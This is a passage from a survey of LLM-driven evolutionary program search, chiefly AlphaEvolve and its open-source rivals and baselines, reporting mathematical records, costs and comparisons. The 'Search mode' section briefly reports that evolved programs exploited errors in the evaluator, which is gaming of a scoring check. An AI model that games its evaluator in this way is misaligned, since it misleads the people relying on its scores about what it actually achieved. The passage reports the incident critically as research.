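A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported many more applications. Google now regularly uses the system to design TPUs, and the next generation of chips includes one of its circuits, which Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, calls counterintuitive. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20 percent the extra data that Spanner, Google's large database system, writes to storage.

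Some of the reported gains are in science. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. It also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through power grids, raising the share of cases in which the network finds a workable plan from 14 percent to more than 88 percent. These figures, too, come from Google and its partners, and the report gives few details of how they measured them.

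AlphaEvolve is also a commercial product, which Google offered to selected customers from December 2025 and opened to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Google supplies the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler, while the customer is responsible for the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. Customers can run the evaluator on their own computers and send back only the scores.

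*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports results from early customers. Klarna, a payments company, tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The retailer Coolblue improved its sales forecasts by more than 5 percent in 200 iterations. These are testimonials in a product announcement, where Google has no reason to include failed projects, but they are consistent with the white paper's claim that thousands of samples or fewer can be enough.

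In one testimonial, researchers at Old Dominion University describe searching for programs that model how death rates rise with age. They report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a model from the 1990s in about 500 evaluations, without prior knowledge of the literature. The lack of prior knowledge is doubtful, because the language model had probably read about such models in its training data, even if the prompts didn't mention them.

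Designing the evaluator can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the first results. By contrast, Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement says the team set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours.

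## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and the records since

Google DeepMind's white paper mostly presents AlphaEvolve's successes. Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues tried the system on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and set out to report every result, including the failures.

The 67 problems, some solved and some unsolved, come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most are about how large or small some quantity can be. As with cap sets, an example that AlphaEvolve finds can set a record but can't show that nothing better exists.

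AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, beat it on several and fell short on others. The first two results below are improvements, the third is a match and the fourth falls just short.

| Problem | Best result before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
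| Lowest energy of 306 electrons on a sphere | 43,862.5698 | 43,862.5698 |
| Widest spacing of 200 points on a sphere of radius 1 | 0.2610 | 0.2608 |

The team also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none, which is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true because the search could have missed one. On one problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept returning a different answer from the one the researchers expected, and they realized they had overlooked the condition that the roots must add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities based on its answer, and another mathematician later proved them.

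Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and the researchers say they got better at writing prompts with practice. But one setup is rarely enough. The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each.

### Search mode

On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to write a mathematical function directly. Each call to the language model produced one candidate, which the evaluator could score almost instantly, so most of the search time was spent waiting for the model. To get more out of each call, they also scored thousands of simple variations of every function. This worked badly, partly because it made the search depend on variations they had chosen, and partly because the evolved functions exploited errors in the evaluator.

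That failure led to search mode, which became their standard method for finding constructions. Each evolved program searches for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates.

The evaluator can give each new program the best construction found so far and score the program on how much it improves that construction. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early in the search, and those that make fine adjustments later. The final construction often comes from a series of specialized programs, perhaps none of which would have found it alone. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports better results from the same feature. Each program ran for about five hours, starting from the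 best solution its parent had found.

One of the autocorrelation problems in the study shows how far this can go. Take a function f that is never negative, and combine it with itself to get

g(t) = ∫ f(x)·f(t − x) dx

The problem is to find how large the ratio ∫g² / (∫g · max g) can be. The ratio can't exceed 1, because g² is never larger than g · max g, and the ratio would equal 1 only if g were constant wherever it isn't zero. If f is 1 on an interval of length 1 and 0 elsewhere, g is a triangle and the ratio is 2/3.

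The best known ratio had been 0.8892, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust f in the direction that raises the ratio fastest. When the team saw this, they ran AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours its programs were using gradient-based methods too, and it eventually reached 0.961 with an f that has 50,000 steps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system whose language model also learns during the search. It gives 0.9414 as the best human result and reports 0.9469 for its own system, though that system's programs ran for less than six minutes each.

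Like FunSearch, search mode works best when the score reflects partial progress. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The evaluator measured how far each pair was from touching exactly and added up the squares of these errors. A count of touching pairs would have been less useful because it stays the same while two cylinders move closer together. In two hours, AlphaEvolve reduced the total to about 10⁻²³. An earlier team needed about four months of computing time for one solution, but they also proved that it was exact, which AlphaEvolve did not. With eight cylinders the total never fell below 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible but doesn't prove it.

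### Generalizer mode and Kakeya sets

The programs that search mode produces are hard to interpret, and a construction for one size may reveal nothing about the next. In *generalizer mode*, the evolved program must solve the problem for any size. The evaluator runs it on many sizes and averages the scores, so a trick that works for only one size scores poorly.

Georgiev and colleagues tried this mode on a puzzle about how far a stack of n blocks, each of width 1, can extend over the edge of a table. The answer is ½(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n), so four blocks can reach 1.04, slightly more than one block's width. They disguised the puzzle by describing it only through the scoring code, and AlphaEvolve found the general solution within one or two iterations. The puzzle is famous, so the language model may still have recognized it. They also found that programs generalized better when the prompts showed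 earlier solutions only for small sizes.

Some of the mode's best results concern Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set as small as possible. Its points come from a grid with d coordinates, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. Cap sets use the same grid with p = 3. Mathematicians already knew that for large p the smallest Kakeya set has about pᵈ/2ᵈ⁻¹ points, so AlphaEvolve could improve only the smaller terms in the formula.

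In three dimensions, it found a construction with at most

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

points, which works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13 this is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified remainder that could grow in proportion to p. The new construction removes that remainder.

AlphaEvolve produced only the program that builds the set, and testing it on many primes doesn't prove that it works for every prime. The team therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for long mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula for the set's size and proved it correct. They checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation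 worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained the facts it used.

Four dimensions were harder. AlphaEvolve found a set of size

⅛p⁴ + (19/32)p³ + (11/16)p² + O(p^1.5)

where the last term stands for a remainder that grows no faster than a constant times p^1.5. The first two terms again match the earlier record, and the third may be a modest improvement. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which explains the unusual power of p but put the proof beyond AlphaProof. Without an exact formula to compare with the actual sizes, the researchers had to check the proof by hand. They did the same for a five-dimensional construction, which also improved only the smaller terms.

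The four-dimensional set was also close to a published one. After a simple change of variables, the two sets agree exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace, which contains only 1/p of all the points, and are fairly similar inside it. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper with the known construction, although it may have been in the language model's training data. They think people could have found the new set by trial and error, but it would have taken a long time.

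A good average over many sizes can also mislead. In one problem, the aim is to find N numbers with few different sums and few different products modulo a prime p, where N is about the square root of p. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets had slightly fewer than N^1.5 of each, which seemed to beat the known constructions. After analysing the program, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the sets' relatively small size and would disappear as N grew.

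### Nikodym sets and the effect of hints

Nikodym sets are closely related to Kakeya sets. A Nikodym set must contain, for every point in the grid, a whole line through that point, except possibly the point itself. Again, the aim is to make the set as small as possible.

In two dimensions, the team worked with number systems of q = p² elements, where the grid has q² points. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 of them. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q · ln q. The team then reran the experiment, but told the system in the prompt that a set of the better size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and later several different sets that matched the known result. For p = 101, ignoring constant factors, q · ln q is about 94,000 points and q^1.5 is about a million.

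The hint contained no instructions for building such a set, and the researchers call its effect curious. It may have led the language model to recall the known construction, or to abandon an approach that could not reach the target.

The team also saw large effects from hints on other problems. One is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s with low discrepancy, meaning that for any d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on never goes above 2 or below −2. Another concerns difference bases, which are small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some n.

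| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence with discrepancy 2 (maximum 1,160) | 200 | Try sequences that respect multiplication, or nearly do | 380 |
| Difference bases (previous record 2.6571, lower is better) | No improvement | Code for a known construction, Singer difference sets | 2.6390 |

Even with the hint, the sequence was only a third of the maximum length. The researchers suspect that suggesting SAT solvers, which FunSearch's team also tried, could have helped further.

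Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In their experience, it makes the most of the advice in the prompt but keeps to the general idea of that advice. A record from such a run is therefore partly the expert's achievement, and comparisons with human mathematicians should account for that.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a Nikodym set from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers used simpler surfaces and an argument based on random choices to get a set that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record. In three dimensions, their set leaves out about 2.44 · p² · ln p points.

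### Cheap models and parallel threads

The study also tested how much the choice of language model matters, using a different autocorrelation problem for which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known upper bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032. The team compared 50 runs using a cheap model with 20 runs using a stronger one, which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token.

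The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but reached similar results for roughly a tenth of the price. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the old bound for a few dollars in total. The gap in calls tended to be larger on harder problems, and the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets.

Some runs that used only the strongest models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the mix made the proposals more varied.

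They also varied the number of parallel threads, each of which generates and tests new programs. They ran 100 experiments with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20. Runs with more threads reached a good result sooner but used more model calls in total. One likely reason for the extra calls is that threads running at the same time can't build on each other's unfinished programs, so each call has fewer earlier results to draw on.

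### Within reach of current mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics. In their view, nobody had found these because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new and deep insight.

The four-dimensional Kakeya set fits this description well. A construction can look more obvious in hindsight, though, and finding the right combination can still be difficult. After the team announced the bound of 1.5032, the mathematician Damek Davis tried various other optimization methods on the problem and couldn't improve the bound. But AlphaEvolve sometimes missed ideas that people find obvious. It set records for packing 11 and 12 hexagons into a larger one, but one of its arrangements was not fully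 symmetric, and a person later refined the packings.

### Gadgets, Ramsey numbers and Zarankiewicz numbers

A single good example is sometimes enough to prove a theorem about problems of every size. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find such examples in a study of how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. One of these problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. A random division gets 75 percent of the links on average. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than 98.83 percent of the best possible result is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to do it.

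Proofs of this kind translate a problem already known to be hard into MAX-4-CUT piece by piece, using a small network called a gadget for each piece. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some links count up to 1,429 times as much as others. This gadget lowered the threshold from 98.83 to 98.7 percent, so the theorem now also rules out efficient methods with slightly weaker guarantees.

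Checking large gadgets was slow, so the team also used AlphaEvolve to make the checking program 10,000 times faster. Because the faster program might have accepted wrong gadgets, they checked the final ones again with the original brute-force program.

The same three researchers then turned to Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest number of people that always includes a group of r who all know each other or a group of s who are all strangers. Suppose five people sit in a circle and each knows only the two people beside them. No three of them all know each other and no three are all strangers, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. In general, an arrangement of n people with neither kind of group proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1.

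Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, report nine improved lower bounds.

| Ramsey number | Previous lower bound | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

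Each evolved program returned two arrangements. The first had to be valid and earned one point per person, doubled if the arrangement matched the record size and quadrupled if it was larger than the record. The second was larger than the first and could contain forbidden groups. It earned at most another half point, depending on how few forbidden groups it had compared with a random arrangement. The search could therefore reward progress towards a larger arrangement before any program had found a valid one.

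AlphaEvolve also matched the best known bounds for many other pairs, including every pair whose exact value is known. For the two smallest, R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the language model simply recalled the answer. Earlier researchers had usually designed a separate search for a few of these numbers at a time, while AlphaEvolve used one setup to produce all the search programs. But each program seemed to work only for its own pair. Many programs started from structures that mathematicians already used. The program for R(4, 13), for example, started from the same kind of algebraic graph as the previous record but searched differently.

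Other researchers have applied the method without access to AlphaEvolve. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They looked for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but with no three rows and three columns that meet only in ones. The maximum number of ones for a table of a given size is a Zarankiewicz number.

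They found the exact maximum number of ones for three table sizes by constructing tables that matched upper bounds others had already proved. The maximum is 116 for 11 rows and 21 columns, 121 for 11 by 22, and 132 for 12 by 22. They also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes, for which, to their knowledge, nobody had published explicit lower bounds before. The system found the maximum for four of the seven sizes tested with known answers.

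The search used a score adapted from the Ramsey work and cost $15 to $30 for each size. It ran in phases of 100 iterations, each of which took about ten minutes. Bhan and colleagues used both cheap and strong models, relying more on the strong ones in later phases. The cheap models could design a basic program, but the last improvements needed stronger ones.

### Records that other methods overtook

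Other methods soon beat some of AlphaEvolve's records.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1731 |
| Splitting 450! into 450 factors | 133 | 134 | 137 (exact) |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 | 252 |

The first problem concerns how many more differences than sums a set of numbers can have. The set {0, 1, 3} has six distinct sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven distinct differences (from −3 to 3). A formula that also takes the largest number into account gives this set a score of 1 + ln(7/6)/ln 7, or about 1.079. AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 numbers that scores 1.1584. Mathematicians then reached 1.1731 with methods closer to those that produced the record before AlphaEvolve's.

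The second problem is to split the product 1 × 2 × … × N into N factors so that the smallest factor is as large as possible. For N = 4, the product is 24 and the best split is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, so the smallest factor is 2. AlphaEvolve improved on an existing program for 20 values of N. Integer programming, a standard method for optimizing whole-number choices, later gave the exact answers, which showed that AlphaEvolve had found the best possible split in 10 of those 20 cases.

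The Ramsey record lasted about five months. Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number $R(4,20) \ge 252$*, describes a valid arrangement of 251 people, 15 more than AlphaEvolve's. As in the example with five people, they sit in a circle, and two of them know each other if the distance between them around the circle is one of 32 chosen values. Yu used number theory to divide the 125 possible distances into five classes of 25, then searched within pairs of classes using simulated annealing, which is closely related to the Metropolis algorithm. The hardest part of checking the arrangement is confirming that no 20 people are all strangers, which a desktop computer can do in about a second and a half. The same arrangement raised the lower bound for R(4, 21), which had been 242 since 1999.

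AlphaEvolve's program for R(4, 20) had also started from circular arrangements, a promising family. Yu chose a much larger size in advance and used algebra to narrow the possible distances. A search that grows its best arrangement one person at a time could easily miss Yu's solution, because a valid arrangement of 236 people usually can't be extended to 251.

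## Whether the loop beats plain repeated sampling

Evolutionary loops take more work to build and tune than best-of-n, so it matters whether they do better with the same resources. AlphaEvolve scored worse when every prompt contained the starting program, but Google ran that test itself, on only two problems. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so researchers elsewhere have tested open-source loops with a similar design.

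### ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, present a loop from the company Sakana AI that aims to need far fewer samples than AlphaEvolve. It has islands and editable blocks of code like AlphaEvolve, but it chooses parent programs differently. Each program on an island gets the weight

w = σ(λ·(F − m)) · 1/(1 + N)

where F is the program's score, m is the median score on the island, N is the number of offspring the program already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The number λ sets how much the score matters. A program's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

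For example, a program far above the median with four offspring has a weight of about 1 × 1/5 = 0.2. A program exactly at the median with no offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it is 2.5 times as likely to be the next parent. The rule favors the best programs less strongly so that the search doesn't keep returning to one good program.

ShinkaEvolve is also designed to avoid wasting evaluations. Before it runs a new program, it measures how similar the code is to other programs on the same island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The system can call several language models and calls a model more often if its edits have raised scores.

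ShinkaEvolve's best-known test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It slightly beat AlphaEvolve's sum of 2.63586 after trying only 150 programs.

Lange and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing parents on this problem. The first, which amounts to best-of-n, always edited the starting program without feedback and did worst. The second always edited the best program so far, and it improved quickly but soon got stuck. The third, the weighted rule, kept improving throughout the run and did best.

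Later comparisons also include OpenEvolve, the loop behind the new Zarankiewicz numbers.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve against two much simpler methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so the system had a fair chance to perform well.

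The first baseline, *independent sampling*, is best-of-n with up to 2,000 programs.

The second, *sequential conditioned sampling*, is a loop that doesn't select parents by score. The model first writes 20 programs from the starting prompt. In each later generation it writes 20 more, from a prompt that also includes three programs and their scores, chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation. The method runs six separate trials of ten generations each, which produces 1,200 programs, and returns the best one.

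FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both show the model earlier programs and select good ones to show. The second baseline separates these two steps by showing earlier programs without selecting between generations, except to drop programs that fail to run. The model might still imitate the better examples, since it sees their scores. The final choice makes a program at most 1,200 times as likely as a random pick from the whole run would, so it adds at most 7.1 nats. The limit for 2,000 independent samples is 6.6 nats.

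Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper and allowed each method $20 of language-model calls per problem. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve used that model and two cheaper ones from the same family. All the methods got the same prompts, which contained little mathematical advice, and each program could run for up to five minutes. The budget paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The team also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive under the defaults.

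| Problem (better direction) | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
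| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
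| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential conditioned sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three.

The simple loop, sequential conditioned sampling, therefore did about as well as the more elaborate ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling did somewhat worse than both. ShinkaEvolve and sequential conditioned sampling also each beat the record from before AlphaEvolve on four problems, while independent sampling beat it on two. At this budget, showing the model earlier programs seems to help, but choosing those programs by score adds little.

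Plain sampling probably does so well partly because a single program can search a lot in five minutes. On the uncertainty inequality, for instance, a program only has to find three numbers, which a standard optimization routine can do. When the program itself does most of the searching, how the system chose its parent matters less.

AlphaEvolve remained far ahead on two problems. Its set for sums and differences scored 1.1584, compared with 1.1237 for the best $20 run, and it found 593 spheres for the kissing problem, compared with 438 for the baselines. None of the $20 methods reached the pre-AlphaEvolve record on either problem. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts, although Google hasn't published the budget. Gideoni and colleagues note that on the kissing problem, the models' first answers usually listed the spheres directly instead of building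 on known arrangements, so the searches started from much worse arrangements than mathematicians had already found.

The baselines also did well on tasks outside mathematics. On ten programming problems from AtCoder's optimization contests, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with AIDE, a loop built for this kind of competition. Sequential conditioned sampling beat AIDE on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Because first drafts almost always crashed in these competitions, the team let both baselines use error messages to repair their programs, so even independent sampling relied on some feedback.

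OpenEvolve did poorly on the mathematical problems, with an average rank of 3.08 among the four methods. It often crashed with Gemini models, so the team ran it for 300 rounds with two OpenAI models, and it finished six of the nine problems. Because its models and budget differed from those of the other methods, this result is weak evidence about the design of the loop. OpenEvolve did beat both baselines on the second autocorrelation problem, with a result of 0.8903.

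### Hints and search spaces

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result, suggests putting circles in the corners and names a suitable optimization routine. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the task. Part of the system's apparent efficiency therefore comes from the advice people wrote into the prompt.

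The same advice made both baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential conditioned sampling fell from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, which other methods may not share. A different hint, a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centers, did help independent sampling, which then matched ShinkaEvolve's result with 1,000 samples.

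How people set up the problem mattered even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The problem is to find how small the product A(f)·A(f̂) can be for symmetric functions where neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero. Every such function gives an upper bound on the answer.

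The mathematicians who held the earlier record used functions of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) · e^(−πx²)

where H₀, H₄ and so on are standard polynomials, known as Hermite polynomials, evaluated at √(2π)·x. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so the product is just A(f)², and a program only has to choose the coefficients α. AlphaEvolve searched the same family and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value, which suggests that the family contains nothing much better.

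Gideoni and colleagues then changed the family of polynomials being searched. They allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid the numerical errors that larger ones had caused. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times the improvement AlphaEvolve had made by searching the old family.

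Narrowing a search space has the opposite effect. When the researchers capped each circle's radius at 0.1, all three methods packed the square to exactly the same total, 2.514. On each problem, the search space limited how good a solution could be, and every method could get close to that limit.

FunSearch's symmetric builder and AlphaEvolve's complex starting numbers were human choices of the same kind. Search still mattered, because it had to find good coefficients in the larger family. But a simple search is enough for a problem with so few numbers to choose.

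### What happens during a run

Final scores show little about how a loop reached them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded every program, prompt and score in 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used four loops, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, with five language models. Six of the tasks were mathematical, and ten came from AtCoder's optimization contests.

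The winning programs had few ancestors. The median lineage from the starting program to the best one had a depth of 6 on the mathematical tasks and 4 on the contest problems. Most of the other programs in a run were dead ends. The last improvement came about three quarters of the way through the median mathematical run and about halfway through the median contest run.

A short lineage can still involve a lot of selection. If a run divides its 100 programs evenly among six steps and keeps the best program at each step, its lineage could reach 11.2 nats of selection, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 programs once. Real runs divide their attempts less evenly, so this is only a rough guide.

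In the median run, about 30 percent of the lines that an edit added were lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. They typically returned only five iterations after the deletion. In one run, edits twice deleted and restored the line that set a cooling rate of 0.99992. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

The paper's main text describes the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but the definition in its appendix also includes lines that return with different numbers and changes that affect only comments or spacing. The share of exact repeats must therefore be lower than 30 percent, though the repetition is still wasteful.

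A language model also sorted the edits into nine types. The most common type was changing numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Edits that made the code faster had 1.61 times the odds of an improvement, and edits that replaced a central part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had the highest odds, at 3.58 times, but only 104 edits did this, and it was the only type for which the model's labels failed the team's check against human labels.

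Pelleriti and colleagues then tested whether the loop was a good way to adjust numbers. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model to pick up to eight numbers worth changing in each. Bayesian optimization, a standard tuning method, then tried 24 combinations of values without changing anything else in the program, using the earlier scores to decide what to try next.

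Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The team also compared 15 tuned programs with the best program from the full original run, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest gain was on the problem of placing points so that they form no small triangles. The loop had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a tuned program from the middle of the same run scored 0.886.

For these programs, a low-compute tuning method could do most of what the loop's later iterations did. X-evolve already leaves such adjustments to a separate search. But tuning started from programs the loop had written, so the experiment can't show how far tuning would have got without the loop's earlier changes. Tuning also replaces one search with another without reducing the amount of optimization.

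In another test, the team went back to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The answers nearly always ran, but they were almost never the same program. In the median case, they scored 76 percent as high as the original. The original programs were often lucky draws, but the same prompts regularly led to other fairly good programs. This fits the idea that the winning steps were mild, but the evidence is indirect because a program's score doesn't measure how likely the model was to write it.

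### Simple loops that search for proofs

FunSearch's developers considered theorem proving outside its scope, but Google DeepMind has since built AlphaProof Nexus, an evolutionary search that writes proofs in Lean. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes its most elaborate version, which keeps a population of proof sketches. These are Lean files that compile but may leave some steps unproved. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, takes a sketch from the population and revises it over several turns, using Lean's error messages. The model can pass individual unproved steps to AlphaProof. The search ends when a sketch has no unproved steps left.

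Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran this agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

They then tried a basic agent, which alternates between writing a proof and checking it with Lean. It solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the researchers credit Lean's feedback and the rapid improvement of language models. They expect simple loops to replace more specialized systems as the models get better.

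The test covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved others. Each new attempt by the basic agent can use the errors that Lean found in the last one, so its attempts aren't independent samples. Its success is evidence that a population of sketches is often unnecessary, but not that feedback is unnecessary.

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) compares independent sampling with repeated correction of earlier attempts on one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Independent sampling produced no complete proof in ten rounds, while repeated correction succeeded after five rounds. This suggests that feedback helps, though a single problem can't settle the question. The result agrees with those from the machine-learning competitions, where the baselines also needed error messages.

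### Small budgets and single runs

Gideoni and colleagues defend their $20 budgets against the objection that they are too small to test evolutionary loops. They say the budgets were at least as large as is usual for such comparisons, and that ShinkaEvolve's own circle-packing run cost about $12. They also cite Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose simple agent remained competitive when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

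The proof results support them only in part. The basic agent found the same proofs, but it cost more on the hardest problems, where a more elaborate search would be expected to help. It also had Lean's detailed feedback, which the two baselines lacked on the mathematical bounds. On the second autocorrelation problem, longer runs improved AlphaEvolve's result from 0.8962 to 0.961, while no $20 method got past 0.8955.

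Another weakness is the small number of runs. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. On circle packing with the plain prompt, only one of its three runs reached its best result, so another run could easily have changed some of the nine comparisons. Without ties, the score between ShinkaEvolve and sequential conditioned sampling was four to three, as one would expect from two equally good methods. By contrast, *h1* (2026) reports results from ten attempts per problem for the full AlphaProof Nexus agent. On six Erdős problems, the agent succeeded in an average of 71.67 percent of attempts, so even a strong system often fails on a problem it can solve.

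Some of the problems are also poor tests because every method gets close to the best possible score. On the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same values, and AlphaEvolve's were almost identical. Such ties count in the baselines' favor when the measure is how often they match or beat the loop, but they don't show which method would do better on a harder problem.

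Selecting parents by score should matter most when a result needs many improvements in a row, as in the coin example. The winning programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' runs had lineages of only four to six steps, while AlphaEvolve's matrix program had a lineage of 15. If a loop's advantage grows with the length of the lineage, it should be smallest in short runs with small budgets.

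## Systems whose proposer is trained or reasons at length

In the searches described so far, the language model stays the same throughout, and only its prompts change. Two systems from late 2025 and early 2026 also train the model during the search, on the one problem they are trying to solve. Other recent systems don't train the model during the search but use one that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers. Both changes make it harder to call a proposal mild.

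### Training on a single problem

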